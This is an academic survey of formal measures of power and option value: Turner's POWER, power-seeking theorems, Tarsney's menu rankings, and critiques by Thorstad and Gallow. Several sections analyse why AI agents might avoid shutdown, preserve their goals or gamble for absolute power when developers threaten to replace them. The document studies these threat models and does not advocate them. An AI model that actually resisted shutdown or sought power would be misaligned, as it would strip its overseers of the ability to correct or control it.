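Keeping options open is most valuable when a decision is irreversible and better information will arrive later. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that someone who compares only the average benefits of the alternatives will be too quick to take an irreversible step, such as building on wild land, because the comparison omits the chance to decide later, when they know more.

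For example, suppose an agent manages an old archive for a company. There is a 30% chance that an auditor will ask for the archive, which is worth €100 if that happens and nothing otherwise. Deleting it now saves €40 in storage costs, while deleting it in a month saves €35. If nobody will learn during that month whether an auditor will ask, keeping the archive is worth only €30 on average, so the agent should delete it now.

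If the company will hear about the audit within the month, waiting is better. There is a 30% chance that the agent keeps an archive worth €100 and a 70% chance that it deletes the archive and saves €35, for an average of €54.50. Deleting the archive now leaves a menu with one option, while waiting leaves two. The larger menu is worth the extra expense only if the agent is likely enough to learn which option to choose, which here means the chance of hearing in time must be above about 26%.

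The same distinction appears in how we average over goals. If the agent learns the goal before choosing an option, a menu is worth

Σ pⱼ max uⱼ(x),

but if it has to choose first, the menu is worth only

max Σ pⱼ uⱼ(x).

The second figure is never higher than the first, and the difference is the value of the information. For Kamala, the dance film and the fight film together are worth 4 if she learns her mood before choosing, and 0 if she doesn't. Foster adds that a compromise becomes useful when she has to choose first. If Kamala is cautious and has to book before she knows her mood, she might well pick the balanced film, which she would never watch if she knew her mood.

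An AI agent may be uncertain about its user's goal, or an evaluator may be uncertain about the agent's. If the office agent serves users with the usual requests and can ask each one what to do, it succeeds 80% of the time with menu B and 30% with menu C. If it has to guess, its best policy is to save the report with menu B, which succeeds 70% of the time, and to pay the invoice with menu C, which succeeds 15% of the time. But if the agent has its own goal and only the evaluator doesn't know it, the agent has nothing to learn before it acts. The evaluator should then use the first formula, even if the agent places no value on keeping its options open.

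## Average success across many goals

Arrow's formula averages the best score that a menu offers under each possible preference. In a paper first posted in 2019, Turner and colleagues use the same idea to measure an agent's power in a Markov decision process. They formalize a prominent view in philosophy that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They treat each goal as a reward function and average the reward that a perfect agent could collect under each one. They call this average POWER.

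### What the formula measures

An agent in state s with discount factor γ has

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)],

where R is a reward function from the goal distribution, E is the average over that distribution, and V(s, γ) is the most discounted reward that any policy can collect under R, starting from s.

The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer change it. The factor at the front divides by the value of receiving a reward of 1 on every future step, which is γ + γ² + γ³ + …, or γ/(1 − γ). This is 9 when γ = 0.9 and 99 when γ = 0.99. The division gives an average reward per step, so patient agents don't seem more powerful merely because they count more future reward. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

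Turner and colleagues illustrate the formula with three states, giving every state an independent random reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.

- In the shutdown state, the agent stays where it is forever. Its average reward is 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2.
- In the middle state, the agent can stay or step to a neighbouring state, but from there it has to come straight back. Its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).
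- In the free state, the agent can stay or move to a neighbouring state and remain there. It gets the higher of two random rewards on every step, which is 2/3 on average, so its POWER is 2/3.

In the middle case, the agent moves back and forth if the neighbour has the higher reward, and otherwise stays. On odd-numbered steps it gets the higher of the two rewards, which averages 2/3. On even-numbered steps it is always in the original state, whose reward averages 1/2. The second step in each pair is discounted by γ relative to the first, so weighting the two averages by 1 and γ gives the formula. At γ = 0.5 the result is 0.61, between the values for the other two states. It falls towards 0.58 as γ approaches 1, because the forced returns then count almost as much as the free moves.

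Patience also limits how much POWER can change in a single reversible step. If an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the two states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, or 0.01 when γ = 0.99. So if a patient agent can switch a permission on or off at any time, having it on adds almost nothing to its POWER. Losing the ability to switch it on could matter much more.

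### Reward functions as tastes

If we subtract the present state from a visit distribution and rescale the rest, we get a lottery over future states. POWER is the value of the best lottery on the agent's menu for each reward function, averaged over reward functions. This is the form Kreps derived for people who value flexibility, with reward functions as the tastes and with probabilities specified in advance, as in Arrow's version.

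POWER therefore satisfies both of Kreps's axioms, and letting the agent randomise doesn't raise it. Turner and colleagues leave out policies that aren't the single best choice for any reward function. In the free state, for example, alternating between the two states is never better than staying in whichever has the higher reward.

Suppose an agent can choose among n permanent outcomes, whose rewards are again independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Its POWER is the average value of the highest reward. If we draw one more number in the same way, the chance that it falls below the highest reward is equal to that reward. Averaged over all possible rewards, this chance is therefore equal to POWER. It is also n/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 numbers is equally likely to be the highest. POWER is therefore n/(n + 1), whatever the discount factor.

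This rises with n, so POWER ranks these menus in the same order as counting does. The office agent's menus A, B and C score 0.50, 0.92 and 0.75. Dividing Foster's scores, which treat all preferences as equally likely, by 14 gives the same numbers. The order would be the same for any other reward distribution, provided that rewards are independent, identically distributed across outcomes and not constant. Under these conditions, Pattanaik and Xu's three axioms all hold.

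POWER's match with counting outcomes depends on the outcomes being available at once. Suppose one state gives immediate access to three permanent outcomes, while another leads to eight after a waiting step. The first has a POWER of 0.75. The second has a POWER of (1 − γ)/2 + 8γ/9, because the agent has no control over its reward while it waits. The second value is 0.69 at γ = 0.5 and 0.85 at γ = 0.9, so an impatient agent has more POWER in the first state and a patient one has more in the second.

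### Correlated rewards and near-duplicates

Treating the ten folders' rewards as independent is a strong assumption. It implies that knowing how much an agent wants the report in folder 1 doesn't help predict how much it wants the report in folder 2. If each goal instead gives all ten folders the same reward, menu B offers a choice between only two different rewards, and its score falls from 0.92 to 0.67, below menu C's 0.75.

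The goal distribution therefore serves the same purpose as the similarity relation in the rules for counting only options that differ. It can also represent partial similarity. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a probability q that the agent doesn't care which folder it uses, and that otherwise the folders' rewards are independent. Menu B then scores 0.67q + 0.92(1 − q), which ties with C when q is two thirds. If q is higher, the evaluator will rank C above B.

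### Three certain options or a gamble on nine

Two measures can rank every menu in the same order and still rank actions differently when chance determines which menu an agent gets. Turner and colleagues define one action as seeking more POWER than another if it leads to higher POWER on average. This definition depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

Suppose an agent can either keep a menu of three permanent outcomes or take a gamble that is equally likely to leave it with nine outcomes or one.

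| Measure to average | Three for certain | Nine or one | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 3 | 5 | The gamble |
| POWER, with independent uniform rewards | 0.75 | 0.70 | The certain menu |
| Logarithm (base 2) of the number | 1.58 | 1.58 | Neither |

All three measures rank nine options above three, and three above one, but they differ in the size of the gaps. Going from three options to nine adds six to the count, while going from three to one subtracts only two. POWER rises by 0.15 with the gain and falls by 0.25 with the loss, because an agent with three options will usually already have one that suits it fairly well. The logarithm rises and falls by the same amount, because nine is three times three and one is a third of three. Since empowerment equals this logarithm when outcomes are certain, an evaluator who averages empowerment would be indifferent between three options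 and an even chance of nine or one.

The axioms for counting can't settle this because they concern only the order of menus. One advantage of POWER is that its numbers measure average success across the goals, but the answer still depends on the goals. Suppose each outcome has an independent 1% chance of being what the agent wants, and anything else is worth nothing to it. The agent then succeeds 3.0% of the time with three certain options and 4.8% of the time with the gamble. POWER still ranks menus by their number of options, but the gamble now scores higher.

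### What "most goals" means

POWER also depends on the goal distribution in deterministic environments. If an evaluator is certain that an agent wants only to be in the shutdown state, that state has the highest possible POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore prove results about most goal distributions, and they determine what counts as "most" by swapping rewards between states.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives an example from the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills it. If it goes right, it can reach a cherry or an apple. Suppose its goal assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to death, the cherry and the apple in some order. Death has the highest value in two of the six possible orders, and a fruit does in the other four. So most of these goals favour going right, although a particular player may well have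 one of the two that favour death.

The general argument applies when relabelling states can turn everything the agent could do from state L into something it could do from state R. If L has more POWER than R under some goal distribution, swapping the rewards of the relabelled states gives a distribution under which R has more POWER than L. Different distributions have different swapped versions, so among all the rearrangements of a given distribution, at least as many favour R as favour L. This holds at every discount factor, and a similar argument shows when the action with more options is optimal for most goals.

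The success of an agent that cares about its average reward over an unlimited future depends on where it can settle. Turner and colleagues prove that such agents tend not to settle in any particular state if they could settle in others. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can never leave, so avoiding it is optimal for most goals. In Pac-Man, a player who stays alive can reach thousands of other long-run patterns.

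The basic theorem guarantees only that the goals on one side are at least as numerous as those on the other. The results for very patient agents cover only where optimal policies end up, so a robot that rarely settles in the middle of a room may still pass through it often. An action that leads to a state with greater POWER also isn't always optimal for more goals. In one small environment, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The first action is a detour for most goals, and it is optimal for only a third of random goals, compared with two thirds for the second.

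Counting rearrangements is also a form of anonymity, applied to goals instead of menus. It gives equal weight to a goal that rewards death and one that rewards eating a cherry, regardless of what we know about the agent's designers. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

### POWER and empowerment

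Empowerment is the most information that an agent's actions can convey to later states, and it requires no goal distribution. Turner and colleagues argue that it nonetheless gives the wrong answer in some simple environments. To calculate it, one must choose how many steps to look ahead, and in one of their examples the result keeps changing as that number alternates between odd and even. POWER accounts for the whole future through the discount factor γ, and it converges as γ approaches 1.

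Turner and colleagues also point out that measuring empowerment at one future moment misses how choices combine over time. Suppose an agent visits one of two states today and one of two other states tomorrow. In one environment, today's choice fixes tomorrow's state. In another, the agent can choose freely on both days. In either environment it can reach two states on each day, so its empowerment is 1 bit whether we look one day ahead or two. But if each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the highest reward the agent can get averages 0.62 a day in the first environment and 0.67 in the second. They suggest that empowerment could handle such cases if it measured information about the whole sequence of states. The agent would then have 1 bit of empowerment in the first environment and 2 bits in the second.

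POWER doesn't automatically correct empowerment's failure to account for how much outcomes matter. In the earlier example, one agent can set a status light to any of 1,024 colours and the other can keep or erase a hospital's patient records. With independent uniform rewards for each permanent outcome, the first has a POWER of 0.999 and the second 0.67. If every goal gives all the colours the same reward, the first agent's POWER drops to 0.5 and the ranking reverses. An evaluator can justify that change, but has to make it in the goal distribution.

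POWER also includes rewards that the agent will get whatever it does. An agent in permanent shutdown can't influence anything, so its empowerment is 0, but its POWER is 1/2. Centring the rewards on zero fixes this, and a menu of n outcomes then scores n/(n + 1) − 1/2. Centring also lets an evaluator give more weight to larger stakes without crediting the agent for rewards it would get anyway. If rewards for the patient records vary over a range 100 times as wide as those for the colours, the agent with the records scores 16.7 and the agent with the colours scores about 0.5, even if the colours' rewards are all independent.

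### Policies the agent cannot find

V(s, γ) is the reward of a perfect policy, which can include actions that the agent has no realistic way of finding. A person following some policy would pick the winning numbers in next week's lottery, but it seems wrong to say that a person who buys a ticket has the power to win. Similarly, under some policy, the office agent types the correct password to an account it has never been able to open.

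Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows for each goal. In their example, one state leads to two outcomes that the agent can easily find. Another leads to three, but two of these require particular actions among an astronomically large number. With uniformly distributed rewards, ordinary POWER is 0.67 for the first state and 0.75 for the second. The second version gives 0.67 and 0.50 for an agent that knows of only one outcome from the second state. As the agent learns more, its POWER under this version rises even if its permissions stay the same. To use this version, an evaluator would have to estimate what the agent knows, and the estimate could go out of date quickly.

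### What the theorems leave open

Some researchers use these theorems to support the instrumental convergence thesis that certain intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, help with a wide range of final goals. Tarsney, whose account of power closely resembles that of Turner and colleagues, objects that results that depend on substantial assumptions about goals or environments give this thesis only limited support.

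The most detailed criticism is philosopher David Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), which distinguishes the claim that power would help agents achieve many goals from the claim that they are likely to pursue it. Thorstad would not rob a bank, for example, even though money would help with many goals, because other things matter too. Arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe depend on an even stronger claim, that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. A theorem about keeping options open or avoiding shutdown doesn't establish this. An agent that wants to help people, or to save the whales, also has more POWER when it has more options.

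Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds a thought experiment about how the theorems count. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can only count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, going there is optimal under most rearrangements of rewards. We could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, in which case the threat has an easy technical fix. Or we could say that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, but then we can no longer infer much from shutdown being only one state.

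Dreamland raises the same problem as the near-duplicate folders. Suppose an agent can choose between shutdown and three other permanent outcomes, with independent rewards. Shutdown is best for 25% of goals. If 97 dream states with independent rewards replace shutdown, the best outcome is a dream state for 97% of goals. If the dream states all share a single reward, they are best for only 25% of goals. A defender of the theorems can reasonably assume a shared reward, but the conclusion then comes from a judgement about which outcomes agents will care about, not from counting states.

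Thorstad also denies that we can learn much about an actual agent by rearranging its goals. Someone who values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100 could have had these values the other way round. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, most rearrangements will favour a crime. But this doesn't make the person any more likely to commit one, because their values came from upbringing and character, not a random draw. Likewise, the chance that an AI agent resists shutdown depends on how its designers trained it.

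This objection to the step from "most rearrangements" to "probably" seems right, but it doesn't show that training will produce safe goals. That needs separate evidence. Thorstad reports asking GPT-4o, a language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer sooner, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. The answer shows that the model could identify the moral problem, but it is weak evidence of safe goals, since a model's answer about a hypothetical case may differ from its behaviour during a long task.

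These objections also matter less when POWER is used only to describe an agent's position. It can show that a new tool lets an agent achieve more goals without implying that the agent wants the tool or would resist losing it.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner has criticised the early work on different grounds. In a May 2023 note on the blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner calls it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of reward's role in training. Reward changes a network's future behaviour, but the resulting agent need not have reward as a goal or try to maximise it. Theorems about optimal policies may therefore have little bearing on the agents that developers actually train.

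Turner and Tadepalli had already replaced optimality with a weaker condition they call retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging its settings can turn every choice from the first set into a choice from the second. The settings might be a reward function or any other input. If there are n such rearrangements, all leading to different settings, then at least n times as many settings favour the second set as favour the first.

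The theorem doesn't require the agent to maximise anything. In one example, a rule takes a number from 1 to 6 as its setting and chooses death only if the number is 1. Changing the 1 to any other number makes the agent survive, so five of the six settings lead to survival. A rule that chooses death at every setting is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

An agent's behaviour depends heavily on what it can be retargeted towards. Suppose a player has five possible first moves and dies unless it climbs down a ladder. If its settings reward the moves themselves, at least four times as many settings favour one of the other moves as favour the ladder, so the player usually dies. If its settings reward later outcomes, most of them favour survival, because staying alive leads to more outcomes.

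Turner and Tadepalli's main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which a player collects items from a series of rooms. An early learning algorithm called DQN never learned to leave the first room, so changing the rewards could not make it leave. A better algorithm can reach a sword several rooms away. If it stays in the first room because the key there has a higher reward than the sword, swapping the two rewards makes it leave. They speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, and that agents may therefore start to seek power only once they are good enough to succeed at it.

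This answers the objection that trained agents aren't optimal, but not Thorstad's objection about rearrangements, since the theorem still counts all of an agent's possible settings equally. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) comes closer to answering Thorstad's objection by considering only goals that fit what the agent did in training. For example, developers trained an agent on a game in which a coin was always at the end of the level. Wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end both fit that training, but they lead to different behaviour when the coin is somewhere else.

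Suppose such an agent enters a new situation in which it can shut down or continue, and it can't return to any state it saw in training. Swapping the rewards of two new states doesn't change its behaviour in training, so the swapped goal fits the training just as well. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can keep revisiting produces a goal that favours continuing. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training (90% for nine states) lead the agent to avoid shutdown, ignoring ties.

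A state is suitable if the agent cares enough about the future for repeated visits to outweigh a single one. If the agent needs three steps to reach a state where it can remain, γ must be above about 0.62. The theorem also assumes that no reward is negative and that shutdown gives its reward only once, which favours continuing. At γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.1 on every step is worth twice as much as a single reward of 1 for shutting down. If rewards could be negative, some agents would shut down to avoid further losses.

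Krakovna and Kramar list these conditions as simplifications, along with the assumptions that training gives the agent a goal and that this goal is drawn at random from those that fit the training. Thorstad would dispute the random draw. Two goals can fit the same training equally well without being equally likely to result from it, because a network may learn some kinds of goal much more easily than others. If training on ordinary office work tends to produce agents that also accept shutdown in unfamiliar situations, the proportion that resist could be far below 90%. It could be above 90% if that training tends to produce agents that put finishing the task first.

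## Limits on any complete ranking of power

Changing the goal distribution can reverse how POWER ranks two menus. Tarsney instead looks for rankings that predict what agents with unknown goals will choose under any goal distribution, within broad limits. Such rankings exist, but none is complete.

### Randomly generated goals

In Tarsney's framework, a goal is a utility function that gives each outcome a value from 0 to 1. There are finitely many outcomes, and at least three. The agent chooses the lottery with the highest average utility and picks at random between equally good options. Its goal counts as randomly generated if it comes from a probability distribution with these properties:

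- Symmetric: swapping utilities between outcomes always produces an equally likely goal.
- Regular: every region of possible goals, however small, has some probability.
- Almost surely non-uniform: there is no chance that the agent values all outcomes equally, since it would then have nothing to pursue.

Tarsney intends these conditions to express only ignorance about the agent's goals. They don't require the utilities of different outcomes to be independent or evenly spread between 0 and 1, so very different distributions satisfy them.

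Suppose such an agent must choose between two menus of lotteries. It favours a ranking weakly if it is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked menu as the lower one, strictly if it is more likely to, and absolutely if it does so with probability 1. In each case, this must hold under every distribution that meets the three conditions.

### Four ways to compare menus

Set inclusion ranks menu M above menu N if M contains every lottery in N and at least one more. A random agent is more likely to choose M than N. Suppose one menu offers only "do nothing" and another also offers paying an invoice. If no agent values the two outcomes equally, half of all agents want the invoice paid and choose the larger menu. The other half are indifferent between the menus and toss a coin, so 75% of agents choose the larger one.

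In the general proof, agents can randomise, so a menu of lotteries is a shape without dents or holes. If a lottery in M lies outside N, a flat surface can separate it from N. A goal whose utility rises in the direction away from N then makes that lottery better than anything in N. Slightly different goals do the same, and by regularity they have nonzero probability. No goal makes N better than M, so M is the more likely choice.

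Tarsney's second relation, interiority, is more demanding. A lottery is in the interior of a menu if the menu also contains every lottery close enough to it. M ranks above N if all of N's lotteries are in M's interior. Suppose an agent faces four equally likely outcomes that it can't influence. If it gains the ability to raise the probability of any one of them from 25% to 50%, it benefits as long as it prefers some outcomes to others. In M, an agent can improve on its favourite lottery from N by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, so random agents favour this relation absolutely.

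Both relations leave most pairs of menus unranked, because real choices nearly always close off some possibilities. Tarsney therefore also allows us to relabel outcomes before comparing menus. This again relies on anonymity, the idea that if we don't know what an agent wants, it shouldn't matter which outcomes it controls. With relabelling, inclusion ranks menu B above menu C, as counting does. But if we record only whether the report is saved, the invoice paid and the password changed, relabelling puts B inside C. Tarsney's conditions apply to a given list of outcomes and can't be used to choose that list.

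Relabelling also weakens the prediction. Suppose one position offers a single lottery, with a 1/2 chance of outcome x, 1/3 of y and 1/6 of z. A second position offers a choice of two lotteries, with chances, in the same order, of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping x and y turns the single lottery into one of these two, so the second position ranks higher. But agents that prefer x to y choose the first position and those that prefer y to x choose the second, so the two positions are equally likely to be chosen. The extra lottery helps only agents that would have chosen the second position anyway.

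Interiority with relabelling works better. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a report gets saved whatever the agent does, and otherwise the agent chooses one of four outcomes: the report is saved, an invoice is paid, a password is changed or nothing is done. In a second position, the agent has no influence, and the chances are 70% for the invoice and 10% for each of the others. Swapping the report and the invoice moves this fixed lottery into the interior of the first menu, so the first menu ranks higher. An agent that cares only about the invoice would still prefer the second position, where its chance of success is 70% instead of 40%, but about 65% of agents choose the first if their utilities are independent and uniformly distributed.

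| Relation | How random agents favour it |
|---|---|
| Inclusion | Strictly |
| Interiority | Absolutely |
| Inclusion with relabelling | Only weakly |
| Interiority with relabelling | Strictly |

### Why no complete ranking works

Suppose again that four outcomes are equally likely unless the agent intervenes. Consider two kinds of influence it might have:

- The exclusion menu lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others.
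- The boost menu lets it raise any one outcome to a 1/2 chance, leaving a 1/6 chance of each of the others.

Some agents are easy to please and value every outcome at 1 except one, which they value at 0. Others are hard to please and value only one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0.

| Agent | Exclusion menu | Boost menu |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Suppose 99% of the agents in a goal distribution are almost exactly easy to please, with the bad outcome chosen at random, and the other 1% could have any goal. This distribution is symmetric, regular and almost surely non-uniform, and at least 99% of its agents choose the exclusion menu. If we replace the easy-to-please agents with hard-to-please ones, at least 99% choose the boost menu.

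A complete ranking has to place one of these menus at least as high as the other. If it places exclusion at least as high as boost, it fails under the second distribution, and if it places boost at least as high as exclusion, it fails under the first. Ranking the menus equal also fails, because agents would then have to be equally likely to choose either. So random agents can't favour any complete ranking, even weakly. Tarsney gives a version of this proof for three or more outcomes.

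The result doesn't depend on such extreme goals. If we order an agent's four utilities from worst to best as a, b, c and d, the exclusion menu gives it (b + c + d)/3 and the boost menu gives it d/2 + (a + b + c)/6. The first is larger exactly when b + c is greater than a + d. With independent uniform utilities, this is true of half of all goals. With independent draws from an exponential distribution, which produces many low values and a few high ones, it is true of only 25%, and with the mirror image of that distribution it is true of 75%. (Rescaling each goal to fit between 0 and 1 doesn't affect its choices.)

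The two menus are also the same size. The lotteries over four outcomes form a tetrahedron, with a guaranteed outcome at each corner. Each menu is a smaller tetrahedron at its centre, with edges a third as long. The boost menu's corners point towards the guaranteed outcomes and the exclusion menu's point away from them, so relabelling the outcomes cannot turn one menu into the other.

### What a complete measure has to assume

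A complete measure of power must therefore either assume more about agents' goals or give up predicting their choices. Tarsney considers a natural candidate, which takes every event (that is, every set of outcomes), finds the highest probability the agent can give it, and averages the results. Here is how this and some other measures compare the two menus:

| Measure | Exclusion | Boost |
|---|---|---|
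| Average over events | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| POWER, independent uniform rewards | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| POWER, squares of independent uniform rewards | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Empowerment | 0.42 bits | 0.21 bits |

Squaring the rewards makes very good outcomes rarer, which favours the boost menu. Empowerment ranks the exclusion menu higher even if every agent in question is hard to please and would choose the boost menu.

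*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) builds a complete measure of a person's power from axioms. One of them, neutrality, makes power depend only on how well the person can achieve the various goals, not on which goals they are. Under another, shifting ability from a goal that she is less able to achieve to one that she is more able to achieve increases her power. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) gives the resulting score as

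I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where C(g) is her ability to achieve goal g, the sum runs over a list of goals, and ζ is greater than 1. A low ζ favours being moderately able to achieve many goals, and a high ζ favours excelling at a few.

Suppose C(g) is the highest probability of success, and the goals are the 15 events that contain at least one outcome. The exclusion and boost menus tie when ζ is 1, and exclusion scores higher at any larger value, with 3.02 against 2.90 when ζ is 2. But if the list contains only the four single outcomes and ζ is still 2, boost scores higher, with 0 against −1.17. *Goal Revelation* shows that the score can be read as assuming that every goal on the list is equally likely. The axioms therefore don't remove the need for a goal distribution, because whoever writes the list is choosing one.

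### Reporting a partial ranking

An incomplete ranking fails when the purpose is prediction. An agent offered the exclusion and boost menus will choose one, and we can't use the ranking to predict which is more likely. Describing power doesn't require a complete ranking. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives the example of a wealthy but housebound person and a poor but mobile one. Each can do things that the other can't.

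Oberman therefore defines power in two layers. The first is a partial ranking, in which one position ranks at least as high as another if its menu contains the other's, or equivalently if an agent could do at least as well there whatever its goal. This is the unanimity ranking with every possible goal included. The second layer is a numerical measure that compares the positions the partial ranking can't, but it requires a further input such as a utility function.

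The main argument for reporting the partial ranking first is that it doesn't depend on that further input. No measure that satisfies monotonicity can reverse it, although such a measure can turn a strict ranking into a tie. For example, menu A ranks below menu B by inclusion, but both have an empowerment of 0 bits if the state records only payments and passwords. A reader who disagrees with the evaluator's goal weights can still accept that B gives at least as much power as A.

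For pairs that inclusion leaves unranked, an evaluator can report which goals favour each menu. A company learns more from "B is better for saving reports, and C is better for moving money and controlling access" than from a score of 11 to 3. For the exclusion and boost menus, the evaluator could report that the ranking depends on whether the agent's two middling outcomes are together worth more than its best and worst combined. Settling that requires knowing much less than a full goal distribution, and an evaluator will sometimes know enough.

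A partial ranking leaves most pairs unranked. A company that can afford to audit only one of two unranked agents still has to choose between them, so it needs a numerical score, or at least some judgement about goals. If it publishes the partial ranking beside the score, others can see which comparisons depend on that judgement.

### Having power and pursuing it

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Gallow doubts that power is a convergent instrumental goal. Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes whether power is useful from whether agents will pursue it, but puts more emphasis on the drawbacks of pursuing it. For example, few people try to become billionaires because of the time it would take and the chance of failure.

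Gallow also thinks that some definitions make it trivially true that power is useful. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without any downside, it is useful by definition, but only in the sense that free birthday candles are useful, and we shouldn't conclude from their usefulness that advanced AI systems will collect them. If power instead means having more options, Gallow argues that it isn't always useful, since choosing among many options takes effort and other people may resent whoever has them.

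Tarsney says the results for inclusion and interiority are mathematically elementary but not therefore uninteresting. The results imply that agents may make a sacrifice or take a risk to gain power, and that with interiority every random agent will do so if the sacrifice or risk is small enough. They also support more specific claims. For instance, inclusion ranks survival above destruction if a surviving agent could do nothing and get the same result as a destroyed one. Money, energy and computing power come close to satisfying interiority if they help with every goal, though Tarsney says this takes "quite a bit of idealization".

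This seems a good answer to the charge of triviality. Tarsney's relations compare sets of lotteries without mentioning the agent's ends, so showing that agents favour them requires a proof. Inclusion with relabelling looks equally like a definition of power, but agents don't strictly favour it.

It is less clear how often the relations apply. Gallow argues that descriptions of outcomes should include what the agent did, because the agent may care about that. A destroyed agent and an idle one then produce different outcomes, so survival no longer ranks above destruction by inclusion. Tarsney acknowledges that an agent might dislike power-seeking in itself, which would rule out absolute predictions. But Tarsney replies that if we are ignorant of the agent's preferences, such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction, so the weaker predictions may still hold.

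Gallow's own results use random desires that are independent across outcomes and symmetric around a common average. In a single choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. Where there are several acts or stages, three biases appear:

- It is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance.
- It tends to preserve its present desires. If it can keep them and later pick either a or b, or adopt new ones that will make it pick a, it keeps them two thirds of the time, provided the three possible results have independent values from the same distribution.
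- It prefers acts that allow more choices later. If it can take today's prize or wait for one of four others, it waits 80% of the time under the same assumption.

Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to argue that a preference for later choices is different from a preference for power, though the two look similar. An agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play, with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Many plans begin by playing and only one begins with the safe option, so an agent that selects a whole plan at the start will probably play. It favours the chance of more choices, even at some risk to its life. Tarsney's four relations all leave playing and the safe option unranked relative to each other, so this example doesn't contradict them.

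Gallow adds that getting rid of people might not keep an agent's options open either, because other decision-makers tend to create more decisions for it to make. Thorstad uses this point to argue against the inference that an agent that keeps its options open will seize control.

### Near-absolute power

Tarsney thinks incompleteness matters less when an agent has a chance at absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. A menu that gives absolute power contains every lottery, so it ranks above every other menu by inclusion, and no agent, whatever its goal, does worse with it than with another menu.

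How impressive absolute power is depends on the list of outcomes. An office agent that could choose any of the 13 options on menus A, B and C would have absolute power over that list, but could do very little in the world. Tarsney notes that absolute power may be impossible if we describe outcomes finely enough, and argues that near-absolute power would be nearly as attractive.

This is right as an approximation, but the impossibility result still applies to near-absolute power. Suppose an agent can give any of four outcomes a 99% chance, with the remaining 1% divided equally among the others. A hard-to-please agent gets 0.99 from this menu and only 0.33 from the exclusion menu. An easy-to-please agent gets 0.997 from this menu and 1 from the exclusion menu. The same two goal distributions therefore show that no ranking of these menus predicts choice under every distribution. However, the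 easy-to-please agent gains only about 0.003 from choosing exclusion, and with independent uniform utilities only about one goal in 20,000 favours it. To predict that agents will want near-absolute power, an evaluator mainly has to rule out that they care almost entirely about avoiding one outcome.

Wanting absolute power when it is free doesn't settle how much an agent would risk for it. Suppose an agent can gamble its present menu on gaining absolute power, and gets its worst outcome if it fails. The highest chance of failure it would accept depends on both its goal and its present menu:

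| Agent | From the exclusion menu | From the boost menu |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 0% | 17% |
| Hard to please | 67% | 50% |

Tarsney makes exceptions for agents that already expect very good results without seeking power, and for cases where seeking it has serious drawbacks. If future agents live in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people are far from having absolute power, the theorems may be of little use in predicting what those agents will do.

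In a reply to critics of their work on how humanity might survive advanced AI, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite both Gallow and Tarsney and treat the strength of convergence arguments as an open question. They suggest strengthening these arguments by assuming more about an agent's environment. For example, developers might constantly destroy and replace AI systems and frustrate most of the systems' goals. An agent in that position would have little to lose from a gamble, so even one that is easy to please might accept a high chance of failure.

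## Power among several agents and the power left to people

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's suggestion concerns an AI system whose prospects depend on what developers do to it. Most measures of power treat developers as part of the environment and assign fixed probabilities to their behaviour. If a measure instead treats them as agents who make their own choices, the AI system's action does not determine an outcome, or even a probability distribution over outcomes, unless the developers' choices are also specified.

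Suppose the office agent can request payments, and a second agent, a payment checker, either approves all of the day's requests or holds them all.

| Office agent's action | Checker approves | Checker holds |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Nothing paid | Nothing paid |
| Request payment of invoice 1 | Invoice 1 paid | Nothing paid |
| Request payment of invoice 2 | Invoice 2 paid | Nothing paid |

If the company adds the third action, the office agent's menu grows from two actions to three. But if the checker is holding requests, "nothing paid" is still the only outcome the agent can bring about, so the larger menu gives it no more control. If the checker switched from holding requests to approving them, the agent would have more control with the same menu.

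### Comparing game forms

Bervoets (2006), in *Freedom of Choice in a Social Context*, argues that sets of actions are the wrong things to rank, because a person's freedom can change while their own actions stay the same. A man who walks in a forest every weekend may feel less free after a new law lets his neighbours hunt there, although he can still go for a walk. A patient may become freer when the law allows doctors to practise modern medicine, although the patient's own actions have not changed.

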